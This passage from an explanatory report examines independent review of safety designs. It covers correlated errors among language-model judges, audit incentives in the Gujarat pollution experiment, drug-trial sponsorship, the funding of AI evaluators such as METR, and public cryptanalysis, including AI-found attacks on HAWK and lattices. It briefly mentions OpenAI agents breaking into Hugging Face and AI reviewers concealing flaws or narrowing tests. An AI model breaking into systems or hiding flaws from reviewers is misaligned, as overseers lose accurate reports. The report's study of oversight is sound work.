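More recent measurements support this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three companies' models on 568 questions and found that the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual figure for human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3.

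A larger panel of models does not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

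where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. Adding more judges like these could never raise it above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have been expected to produce fewer than one such case. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong about 9% of the time.

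A safety review differs from a vote, however, because it needs only one reviewer to find a real flaw. In the test of Colombian law, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, but for 98.4% of the questions at least one of the 15 had the right answer. A company that followed up every objection could benefit even when only one reviewer was right, provided someone could tell the correct objection from the wrong ones.

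This approach is limited by how often every model misses the same thing. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. The rate expected from the correlations between pairs of models was a little over 2%, so judging a large panel by those correlations makes it look safer than it is. Seventeen problems is a small sample, though, and Chen's interval for the true rate runs from 3% to about 8%.

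Choosing a reviewer from a different family of models seems to help only slightly. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge the same true and false claims, and used simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Shared errors also depend on how often each model is wrong, so an accurate reviewer from the same family can be a better choice than a less accurate one from a different family.

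Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, a researcher can ask two models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models say yes to both questions, they must share an error. If both get the comparison backwards, neither model contradicts itself, so the check misses the error.

All of these researchers used questions with known answers, because they could not have counted errors otherwise. Looking for an unknown failure mode in a safety design is more open-ended, and models might differ more in what they think of than in which of four options they pick. But when Chen gave models a set of science questions without the multiple-choice options, the share of questions that every model got wrong went up, which is some reason to doubt this.

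### Creating a critic inside the team

If people examine an argument more carefully when they disagree with it, a company might try to create disagreement among its own staff. One old method is to appoint a devil's advocate, a team member whose job is to argue against the plan.

In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups that included a person who really held a minority view with groups that included a devil's advocate. They tested three versions of the devil's advocate, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's own opinion. The groups with a real dissenter came up with more and better solutions than the groups with any of the devil's advocates. In a related experiment, people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of further arguments for the view they already held.

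These experiments are about 25 years old and used small laboratory groups discussing an assigned problem. They measured the ideas people produced, not whether anyone found a known flaw. Still, they fit the account that Trouche and colleagues gave, since a team has little reason to take an objection seriously when it knows the objector is only playing a role. A company would do better to find an employee who actually thinks the design is unsafe, if there is one and that person is willing to speak.

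The psychologist Gary Klein proposed another method in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). Before work starts, the leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed spectacularly. Team members each write down reasons for the failure on their own, then go through the lists together. Because criticism is part of the task, people can raise doubts without seeming disloyal. Writing separately also makes them less likely to copy each other's reasons.

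Klein cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington as evidence that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. That overstates the finding, because the study measured the number and kind of reasons people gave, not whether the reasons were correct. Telling people that the event was certain affected the reasons they gave, while placing it in the past had little effect of its own.

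A later experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem itself on a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered people's confidence in the plan more than criticising it or listing its pros and cons did. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the plan was worse than people thought. And because a premortem relies on the same people, it is better at bringing out doubts that someone on the team already has than at raising possibilities that nobody there would think of, such as Yudkowsky's encrypting device.

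## What changes when the reviewed party picks and pays the reviewer

A premortem only works if people with doubts are willing to voice them. An author may gain by keeping quiet about a flaw, and so may a reviewer who hopes the author will hire them again. Either can also avoid looking hard enough to find a flaw.

The party under review may control the reviewer by choosing them, setting the fee or deciding how long the work lasts. It may even supply the reviewer from its own staff, as when the US aviation regulator lets aircraft makers' employees certify parts of a design. The best evidence on the effects of this control comes from factories in western India, because researchers took it away from a random half of them.

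### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

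Plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 to carry out. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants. For about half of the plants, the researchers picked the auditor at random and a central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges were in a class of auditor that could not audit such plants, so they had no business to win from them. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors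 whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the colleges re-check some of those plants too, without warning the auditors.

The legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% of plants met the limit, but in the re-checks only 41% did. Most of the auditors' figures fell in a narrow band just under the limit, which made the plants look compliant but not unusually clean.

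| Dust readings at 75–100% of the limit | Auditors | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plant hires the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Random assignment, central payment and re-checks | 39% | 14% |

The re-checks did not show the same cluster of readings just under the limit, as they would have if plants had aimed for that band to save money on filters. Auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the re-checks found. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just under the limit cost less than properly measuring and documenting a very clean plant.

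Auditors hired by the plants reported about 85% of readings across all the pollutants as within the limits, but the figure in the re-checks was 56%. The new arrangement cut this gap from 29 percentage points to about 5.

Advance warning could explain part of the original gap. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have cleaned up for the day, so an honest reading might be lower than one from a surprise visit. But plants under the new arrangement had the same warning and more reason to use it, and their gap was much smaller.

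The experiment also gives unusually good evidence that the auditors' motives mattered, because some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time. When the plant had not chosen its auditor, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit. These firms already had the skill to find violations, and they reported more of them when their income no longer depended on pleasing the plant.

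### What happened to the pollution

In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new arrangement. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. The average effect was partly due to a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

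The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters. This fits how the regulator penalized plants, which gave those slightly over the limit little reason to fear an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the excess was under one and a half times.

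### Why nobody knows which change did the work

Each plant under the new arrangement got all the changes at once. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. Auditors who were simply paid more could have kept the money and reported the same figures. If re-checks had been added while plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have remained valuable. Randomly assigned auditors on the old fee could not have afforded to do the measurements.

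Paying auditors for accuracy may have led them to report more pollution. Reported pollution at plants under the new arrangement had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when the bonuses began. That comparison is not randomised, and something else could have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence suggests that re-checks also helped on their own. Among plants that still hired their own auditors, audit firms reported more accurately after one of their clients had recently been re-checked.

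The whole package might also work less well over time because, as Duflo and colleagues point out, the colleges could eventually collude with the auditors.

Dishonesty is harder to catch in AI safety reviews than in these audits. A second dust reading can show that the first was false. But if a second reviewer finds a loophole in a safety design that the first reviewer didn't report, nobody can tell from that case alone whether the first reviewer missed it or hid it. The experiment also suggests that reviewers often don't need to hide anything. An auditor who never took a sample had no violation to conceal, and an AI reviewer could likewise avoid bad news by agreeing to a narrow set of tests.

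### Drug trials and their sponsors

Medicine has far more data on the same question, but none of it comes from randomly assigning sponsors. The main summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. It combined 75 studies. Together, these compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

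Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the drug or device worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 60% of independent studies of a class of drugs had favourable results, the first ratio would imply about 76% for sponsored ones.

The evidence on side effects is weaker. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* summarises an earlier version of the review, which found sponsored studies less likely to report harms. In the 2017 version, the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies could be either less or more likely to report them.

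These ratios do not show that sponsorship causes favourable results. Companies may mostly pay for trials of drugs that already look promising, and those trials should succeed more often. They may also compare the drug with a weak rival or leave disappointing trials unpublished. Readers of the published results can't easily tell these explanations apart. Poor technique is an unlikely cause, since the reviewers found sponsored studies about as sound as the others on standard measures of quality, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment.

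Stephan Heres and colleagues (2006) found that 90% of company-sponsored trials comparing newer antipsychotics directly favoured the sponsor's own drug. Trials of the same two drugs therefore tended to reach opposite conclusions when different companies sponsored them. While a habit of funding only good drugs can't explain this, the choice of doses, patients or outcome measures could, without anyone falsifying a result.

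Funding from other sources may weaken the effect. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found results that favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of trials with mixed funding. This comparison doesn't establish cause either, because outside funders may be drawn to more uncertain questions.

### Who evaluates AI models, and who pays

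AI developers choose most of their own evaluators, and usually evaluate their models themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. Of 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly across developers, and some had received funding from developers they helped to evaluate.

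A small group of charities, companies and governments supplied most of the money behind these evaluations, and the funding was more concentrated than chance would explain. This matters even for an evaluator that takes nothing from the companies it reviews, because its donors can have interests too. The study could count only the funding that evaluators and funders disclosed. It also counted all evaluations equally, though one thorough outside review may be worth more than dozens of routine tests.

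Late disclosure has already caused trouble. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems for testing AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the mathematicians who contributed problems were not told. The arrangement became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Access to the solutions does not prove that OpenAI trained on them, but people who read the score needed to know that OpenAI had that access.

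An evaluator that works for free still needs the developer's cooperation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that outside evaluations usually happen because a company volunteered for one or paid for one, and that the company controls the terms in both cases.

### The dispute over METR

The argument about independence has centred on METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems and reviews developers' claims about risk. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared the arrangement to regulators placing supervisors inside banks.

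Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with people from AI labs. Gyges argued that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has only about 35 employees, few of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. And unlike a bank with its regulator, Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

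The point about staff numbers concerns capacity more than honesty. A small team could check a few important claims well but could not monitor the whole company. The point about access is closer to what happened in Gujarat, where plants could replace an auditor they disliked. If Anthropic dropped METR, METR would lose the inside access that makes its work valuable, and perhaps some of its appeal to donors, though it would not lose a fee.

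Gyges also questioned METR's finances. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. Gyges thought these were worth millions of dollars. METR also has a less direct link to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI nonprofits. Coefficient Giving's main backers have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works there. It funded the organisation that METR grew out of, and later a RAND Corporation programme that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspected that the RAND money was always meant for METR, but admitted having no proof.

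METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, though it describes the free tokens it receives as significant. It cannot accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies, or donations made at their direction. METR used to be less strict. Its founder, Barnes, once wrote that it was open to gifts from lab employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Barnes also acknowledged that METR was not immune from conflicting incentives.

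METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. Disclosure lets readers discount a favourable finding, but they can't know from it how much to discount, and they still won't see any finding the reviewer left out.

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team the access Amodei had promised. Under the independence standard in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's refusal of company money fits this standard well, but its reliance on free tokens and on access that Anthropic controls is harder to reconcile with it.

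METR has published disagreements with Anthropic, which is some evidence that it does not simply approve what it is shown. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but considered it plausible that models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from that review. But these disagreements don't show whether METR would publish a finding that threatened a major release, and nobody has re-checked a random sample of its work as the colleges did in Gujarat.

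Some of the dispute is about what METR is supposed to be. Gyges was attacking Amodei's comparison with bank regulators, which METR's earlier statements do not support. In one of them, reproduced in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worried in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" went beyond what the science supports, since there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

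### Whether experts without ties exist

Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported two more connections. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and one of the lead outside investigators of that incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR, which took part in the investigation, said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR.

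AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading labs are well suited to evaluating models. They have a point, because even an honest outsider will miss most of the flaws in a safety design they barely understand.

Suppose a well-connected expert would find 60% of the flaws in a design, and a reviewer with no ties would find 30% and report them all. By count, the expert is still more useful if they report more than half of what they find, but a count treats all flaws alike. The expert is most likely to withhold the findings that would hurt the developer most, so they could report every minor flaw but keep quiet about one that should stop a release. Any blind spots the expert shares with the author would also lower the 60%.

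Evaluators have tried different rules for managing the conflict. Unlike METR, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, generally charges the companies it works for. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) calls for a market-rate fee that never depends on the outcome, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. A flat fee removes the immediate reward for a favourable result, but the evaluator can still hope for another contract, and that hope was a large part of the problem in Gujarat.

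Rules about individuals also have gaps. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published minimum conditions for independent work. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objected that the Forum's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that its donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In Bak-Coleman's invented example, a company offers an evaluator a job at four times their salary during the evaluation.

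The Gujarat arrangement goes further than any of these rules because the plant has no say over which auditor it gets. AI developers could copy parts of it. They could pay into a common fund, and a second team that could expect no future work from them could repeat a random share of each evaluation. Random assignment would be harder because AI has few outside evaluators, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Learning how a developer works also takes time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to invest in understanding each client. The developer would also have to give access to whichever evaluator it was assigned, which no company has to do while outside evaluation remains voluntary.

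## How cryptographers review each other's designs

Cryptographers publish their designs and let anyone attack them. Nobody appoints the reviewers, and the designers don't pay them or decide when they stop. This avoids the problem that researchers in Gujarat had to solve by taking the choice of auditor away from the plants.

The custom rests on a rule from 1883, when the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for military ciphers. One was that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. An army can't hide a system for long when thousands of people use it, and replacing a leaked key is much easier than replacing the whole system. Kerckhoffs was not thinking about review, but a designer who follows his rule has little to lose by publishing a design and can then ask strangers to look for flaws.

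Publishing a design does not guarantee that anyone competent will read it. In *Amateurs Produce Amateur Cryptography*, Schneier (2015) gave the example of the Open Smart Grid Protocol, a public standard for devices such as electricity meters. Its designers had invented some of its cryptography themselves. Philipp Jovanovic and Samuel Neves later showed that an attacker could recover the key with four queries and about 33 million simple operations, which take an ordinary computer about a second. Schneier advised using only algorithms that are published and have also withstood broad attack.

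Public competitions give experts a reason to attack each other's designs. The US standards agency NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology) used one to choose AES, now the most widely used cipher of its kind. NIST says what it needs, teams submit complete designs, and everyone tries to break everyone else's. NIST drops entries over several rounds and standardises one or more of the survivors. In 2016 it opened a competition for post-quantum cryptography, systems that should resist future quantum computers as well as ordinary ones.

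### Deciding in advance what counts as a break

NIST told entrants what their designs had to withstand. For general-purpose encryption, the definition works like a game. An attacker picks two messages, and a referee encrypts one of them, chosen by a coin toss. The attacker may ask the referee to decrypt anything except that one ciphertext, and then has to guess which message it contains. The system is secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power can do noticeably better than chance:

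$$\left|\Pr[\text{correct guess}] - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| \approx 0$$

For digital signatures, the attacker can get valid signatures on as many messages as they like, and wins by forging a signature on any other message.

NIST also defined five levels of strength. A design reaches the lowest level only if breaking it takes at least as much computation as finding a 128-bit AES key by trying every possibility, which NIST put at about $2^{143}$ elementary operations. An attack that needs only $2^{120}$ operations therefore counts as a break, even though no computer could finish it. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, calls this an "infamously low bar". Counting such attacks as breaks gives users years of warning and stops designers from dismissing an attack because nobody could carry it out.

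Experts sometimes disagree about whether a design meets a given security level. In 2023, Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer who helped design several entries, argued publicly with NIST about whether the smallest version of one winner, Kyber, reached the lowest level. They disagreed about how to measure the computing resources known attacks need, but agreed on what would count as a break.

### Why rivals do the work

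A cryptographer who breaks a well-known design gets a publication and a reputation, and one with a competing entry also gets rid of a rival. In the post-quantum competition, Jintai Ding, a co-designer of the Rainbow signature scheme, and colleagues broke LUOV, a signature scheme by Ward Beullens and others, and Beullens later broke Rainbow.

Cryptographers have the opposite incentive from auditors in Gujarat, who risked losing a client if they reported a violation. This could tempt rivals to exaggerate flaws, but other experts can check a published attack for themselves. In CAESAR, a competition for ciphers that also detect tampering, the committee chose between entries based on published analyses and threatened to disqualify anyone who lobbied it in private.

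Rivalry does less to expose a flaw that several entries share. A team whose design depends on the same mathematical problem as a rival's has little to gain from publicising an attack that would break both.

The bigger constraint is time, because few people can do this work and every competition gives them more designs to analyse. When NIST was choosing AES, a European project called NESSIE complained that experts had spent very little effort on the five finalists compared with the 17 person-years that IBM had spent evaluating DES, the previous standard, in the 1970s. Attackers also tend to concentrate on the entries most likely to win, so an obscure design may survive because nobody looked at it.

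### How many designs failed

*Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Apon and colleagues, 2022) reports how many designs remained at each stage.

| Date | Stage | Designs |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Submitted | 82 |
| December 2017 | Accepted for the first round | 69 |
| January 2019 | Second round | 26 |
| July 2020 | Third round | 15 |
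| July 2022 | Chosen as standards | 4 |
| July 2022 | Kept for a fourth round | 4 |

NIST dropped some designs because they were slow or had no advantage over others, so these figures don't show how many designs were broken. Bernstein counted the broken ones in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023). He treated a submission as broken if its smallest proposed version had turned out to be easier to break than AES with a 128-bit key. By 2023, attackers had broken 33 of the 69 first-round submissions (48%), 21 by the end of the first round and 12 later.

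These figures give a rough idea of how much to trust a design that has survived a year of attack. If a share $f$ of designs falls in the first round and a share $F$ falls eventually, the chance that a first-round survivor is weak is

$$\frac{F - f}{1 - f} = \frac{33/69 - 21/69}{1 - 21/69} = \frac{12}{48} = 25\%$$

The true figure could be higher, because $F$ includes only the breaks that people have found and published so far.

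The submissions NIST chose for its second round did no better. Of those 28 (26 after mergers), 10, or 36%, were broken by 2023. This may be because NIST also valued speed and small keys, and fast designs often have less security to spare. Experts may also have spent more time attacking the designs NIST had picked, in which case some of the rejected designs are probably just as weak and nobody has noticed.

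This is some of the best evidence that authors miss flaws in their own work. The entrants included many leading cryptographers and knew that rivals would attack their designs, yet nearly half of the designs failed. The count also covers every accepted entry, unlike a collection of anecdotes. But the attackers outnumbered each design team and had years to work, so the record doesn't show whether an outsider finds more flaws per hour than an author would.

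### Rainbow and SIKE

Two of the breaks came very late. Rainbow dated from 2005 and was one of three finalists for digital signatures. In February 2022, five months before NIST announced its choices, Beullens published an attack that recovered a secret key for the smallest version in about 53 hours on a laptop. He specialized in the same family of signature schemes, had designed one himself, and had published a weaker attack on Rainbow in 2020.

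SIKE, a system for agreeing on secret keys, grew out of a 2011 proposal. Alagic and colleagues still considered it an attractive candidate in July 2022 because its keys and messages were small, and NIST kept it for the fourth round. Less than a month later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke the smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale independently found a similar attack. An improved attack soon broke the largest version in 11 seconds.

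Castryck and Decru relied on a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani published in 1997. The theorem concerns a more complicated kind of curve than the ones SIKE used, and they knew about such curves because they had earlier tried to build a different cryptographic tool from them. David Jao, one of SIKE's inventors, told *Ars Technica* that someone could have noticed the attack at any time. He added that much of the relevant mathematics is in print but that cryptographers, including himself, do not know it well enough.

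The SIKE case therefore resembles the earlier worked example of a reviewer whose strengths were the opposite of the author's. People with the same training as SIKE's designers might have studied it for another decade and found nothing. But Castryck and Decru already worked on closely related cryptography, which is probably why they saw that an old theorem about curves mattered. Rainbow is weaker evidence that a reviewer needs a different background, since Beullens knew the same field as its designers and kept working on the problem.

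NIST had not standardised either system. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on real internet traffic in 2019, but they combined it with a conventional system, so an attacker would have had to break both.

### Leaving a margin for better attacks

Because attacks improve, cryptographers try to standardise designs that are stronger than the best known attack requires. Many ciphers scramble data in repeated rounds, and analysts attack versions with fewer rounds to see how close they can get to breaking the full cipher. During the AES competition, the cryptographer Eli Biham proposed minimums for two of the finalists: 8 rounds for Rijndael, which had 10, and 17 for Serpent, which had 32. NIST described Rijndael's security margin as adequate and Serpent's as high, and chose Rijndael, which was faster in software.

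Rijndael's thinner security margin has been enough for 25 years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described a new attack, found with an AI model, on versions of AES with fewer rounds. The attack did not affect the full cipher.

A security margin protects only against the kinds of attack it was designed for. NIST and Rijndael's designers said that the table lookups used in AES software were not vulnerable to attackers who measure how long encryption takes. They were wrong, and the resulting leaks have caused security problems ever since. Extra rounds of encryption would not have prevented them. The password program in Yudkowsky's example leaked its secret in the same way.

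### Dual_EC_DRBG

In 2006 NIST standardised Dual_EC_DRBG, a system that generates the random numbers from which computers make secret keys. Cryptographers had already shown in print that its output was not quite random. The system had not gone through a public competition, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects US government communications and spies on foreign ones, had promoted it. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose two of the constants in the standard could have kept a secret number that would let them predict the output.

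Shumow and Ferguson could show that a back door was possible, but not that anyone had the secret number. NIST left the generator in the standard and did not advise against using it until September 2013, after newspapers reported on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. NIST removed the generator in 2014. By then companies had built it into their products. Reuters reported that one of them, RSA, had made it the default in a software library under a $10 million contract with the NSA.

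The reviewers found the opportunity for a back door within about a year of publication, without pay or special access. But they had no power over the standard, and NIST did not consider the unexplained opportunity a reason to withdraw it. Outside experts who examined the affair in 2014 criticised NIST's procedures, and NIST's advisory committee recommended open competitions where appropriate. Dual_EC_DRBG would probably have lost a competition, since it was also much slower than the alternatives.

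### Surviving review is not proof

SIKE's underlying design lasted 11 years before anyone published a serious break. MD5, a method for making short digital fingerprints of files, lasted about 12 years, from 1992 to 2004, although experts had raised concerns much earlier. Somebody may also find a break before anyone publishes one. In 2012, investigators learned that spying software called Flame had been exploiting MD5 with an attack variant that no academic had published.

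A recent example comes from a second NIST competition, for additional signature schemes. According to Encryption Consulting (2026), NIST ended an 18-month round in May 2026 by advancing nine schemes and dropping five. HAWK was one of the nine. In July, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that its Claude Mythos Preview model had developed with a human researcher.

According to The Hacker News (2026), the work took about 60 hours. It reduced the estimated number of operations needed to break HAWK-256, a small version meant as a challenge for attackers, from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$. For the smaller of the two full versions, the estimate fell from $2^{150}$ to $2^{108}$, which is still far more than any computer can perform. But HAWK's main attraction was its compactness, and CyberScoop reported that its keys would have to double in size to restore the lost security.

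HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after the public announcement. According to the newsletter Qtonic Quantum, they had known about the attack since June, so they had weeks to check it. The newsletter also notes that HAWK had been open to attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review. As with SIKE, a new kind of searcher quickly found a weakness that the existing reviewers had missed for years.

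### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind most of the new post-quantum standards. An internal Claude model had found the results. One paper proves that a quantum computer could attack certain "structured" lattices much faster than cryptographers had believed. Structured lattices have a regular pattern that keeps keys small, and NIST's standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA (its versions of the competition winners Kyber and Dilithium) both use them. The other three papers support the security of lattice systems.

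Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of outside cryptographers. The proofs came with computer-checked versions in the language Lean, so the panel's main task was to work out what the theorem meant for systems people use.

That was hard to tell from the theorem alone. A structured lattice consists of $k$ components of size $n$. For a fixed $k$, the attack takes

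$$n^{O(\log n)}$$

steps, which grows much more slowly with $n$ than anyone had expected. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use $n = 256$. Putting that into the formula without its hidden constants gives $256^8$, or $2^{64}$, which would be an emergency. But the constants are enormous, and the exponent also grows with $k$. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the two standards. Older attacks are much cheaper, and those are already impractical. The standards are therefore unbroken even by cryptographers' low bar.

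CIRG also noted that the standards are made stronger by adding components while $n$ stays at 256, whereas the new speed-up applies as $n$ grows. It expected researchers to improve the attack soon and left open whether they could make it a threat to the standards. It recommended continuing to move to post-quantum systems, using the highest security level each application can support, and combining schemes that rely on different mathematics. It urged NIST to standardise more varied designs, even if they are less efficient.

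In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, an article for the security company Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) concluded that the results do not break lattice cryptography. Three independent researchers confirmed the theoretical attack to NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026), and one called it a surprise.

On 3 December, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to speed up their transition and said that cryptographers urgently needed to revise their projections because of what AI can now do. Outsiders reached the same conclusion about the standards, which makes NIST's confidence more credible because NIST chose them itself.

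Some cryptographers were already uneasy about structured lattices. In a June 2026 post on the cr.yp.to blog, Bernstein argued that no expert would still advocate basing security on ideal lattices, a closely related structured kind. He pointed out that a well-known 2012 proof of "very strong hardness guarantees" assumed that problems on those lattices were hard. Bernstein had helped design NTRU Prime, a competitor to Kyber that avoided some of this structure and that NIST had dropped. He therefore had a motive to look for flaws, which others could use as an excuse to discount what he found. He did not predict the new algorithm, but the episode is a reason to take a losing competitor's criticism seriously.

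### Findings that outsiders cannot check

Two days after the lattice papers came out, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately reported other discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Anthropic and OpenAI later said these weaknesses were unrelated to the four papers, according to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026).

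Nobody has said publicly which systems are affected. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that the experts who could explain the discoveries are staying quiet, and argues that the government should brief cryptographers and let them talk. He also describes the NSA's halt to the companies' cryptography research.

Kerckhoffs's principle covers designs and does not require anyone to publish an attack at once. A short delay can protect users, and HAWK's designers were also warned weeks before the public. But until the attack is published, other experts cannot check the finding, look for the same flaw elsewhere or test a proposed repair. Dual_EC_DRBG also gave cryptographers a particular reason to dislike relying on the NSA's word about which weaknesses matter.

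### What the practice depends on

This kind of review works best when failure is easy to recognise. Once somebody has recovered a key or forged a signature, the designer's reputation and the attacker's motives hardly matter, which is why the SIKE and HAWK teams gave up so quickly. Dual_EC_DRBG lasted longer, partly because only someone with the secret number could have fully demonstrated the flaw. Designers of AI safeguards often lack an agreed test like the guessing game, so they can respond to an apparent failure by arguing that the answer was harmless or the situation unrealistic.

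Attackers also need easy access to copies of what they are attacking. Anyone can program a published cipher on a laptop and try millions of inputs without doing any damage. Designers can also publish weakened versions for practice. Microsoft had offered $50,000 for solving a small version of SIKE, and Castryck and Decru's program solved it in about six minutes. A company's most capable AI model is much harder to share, and a smaller copy may not fail in the same ways.

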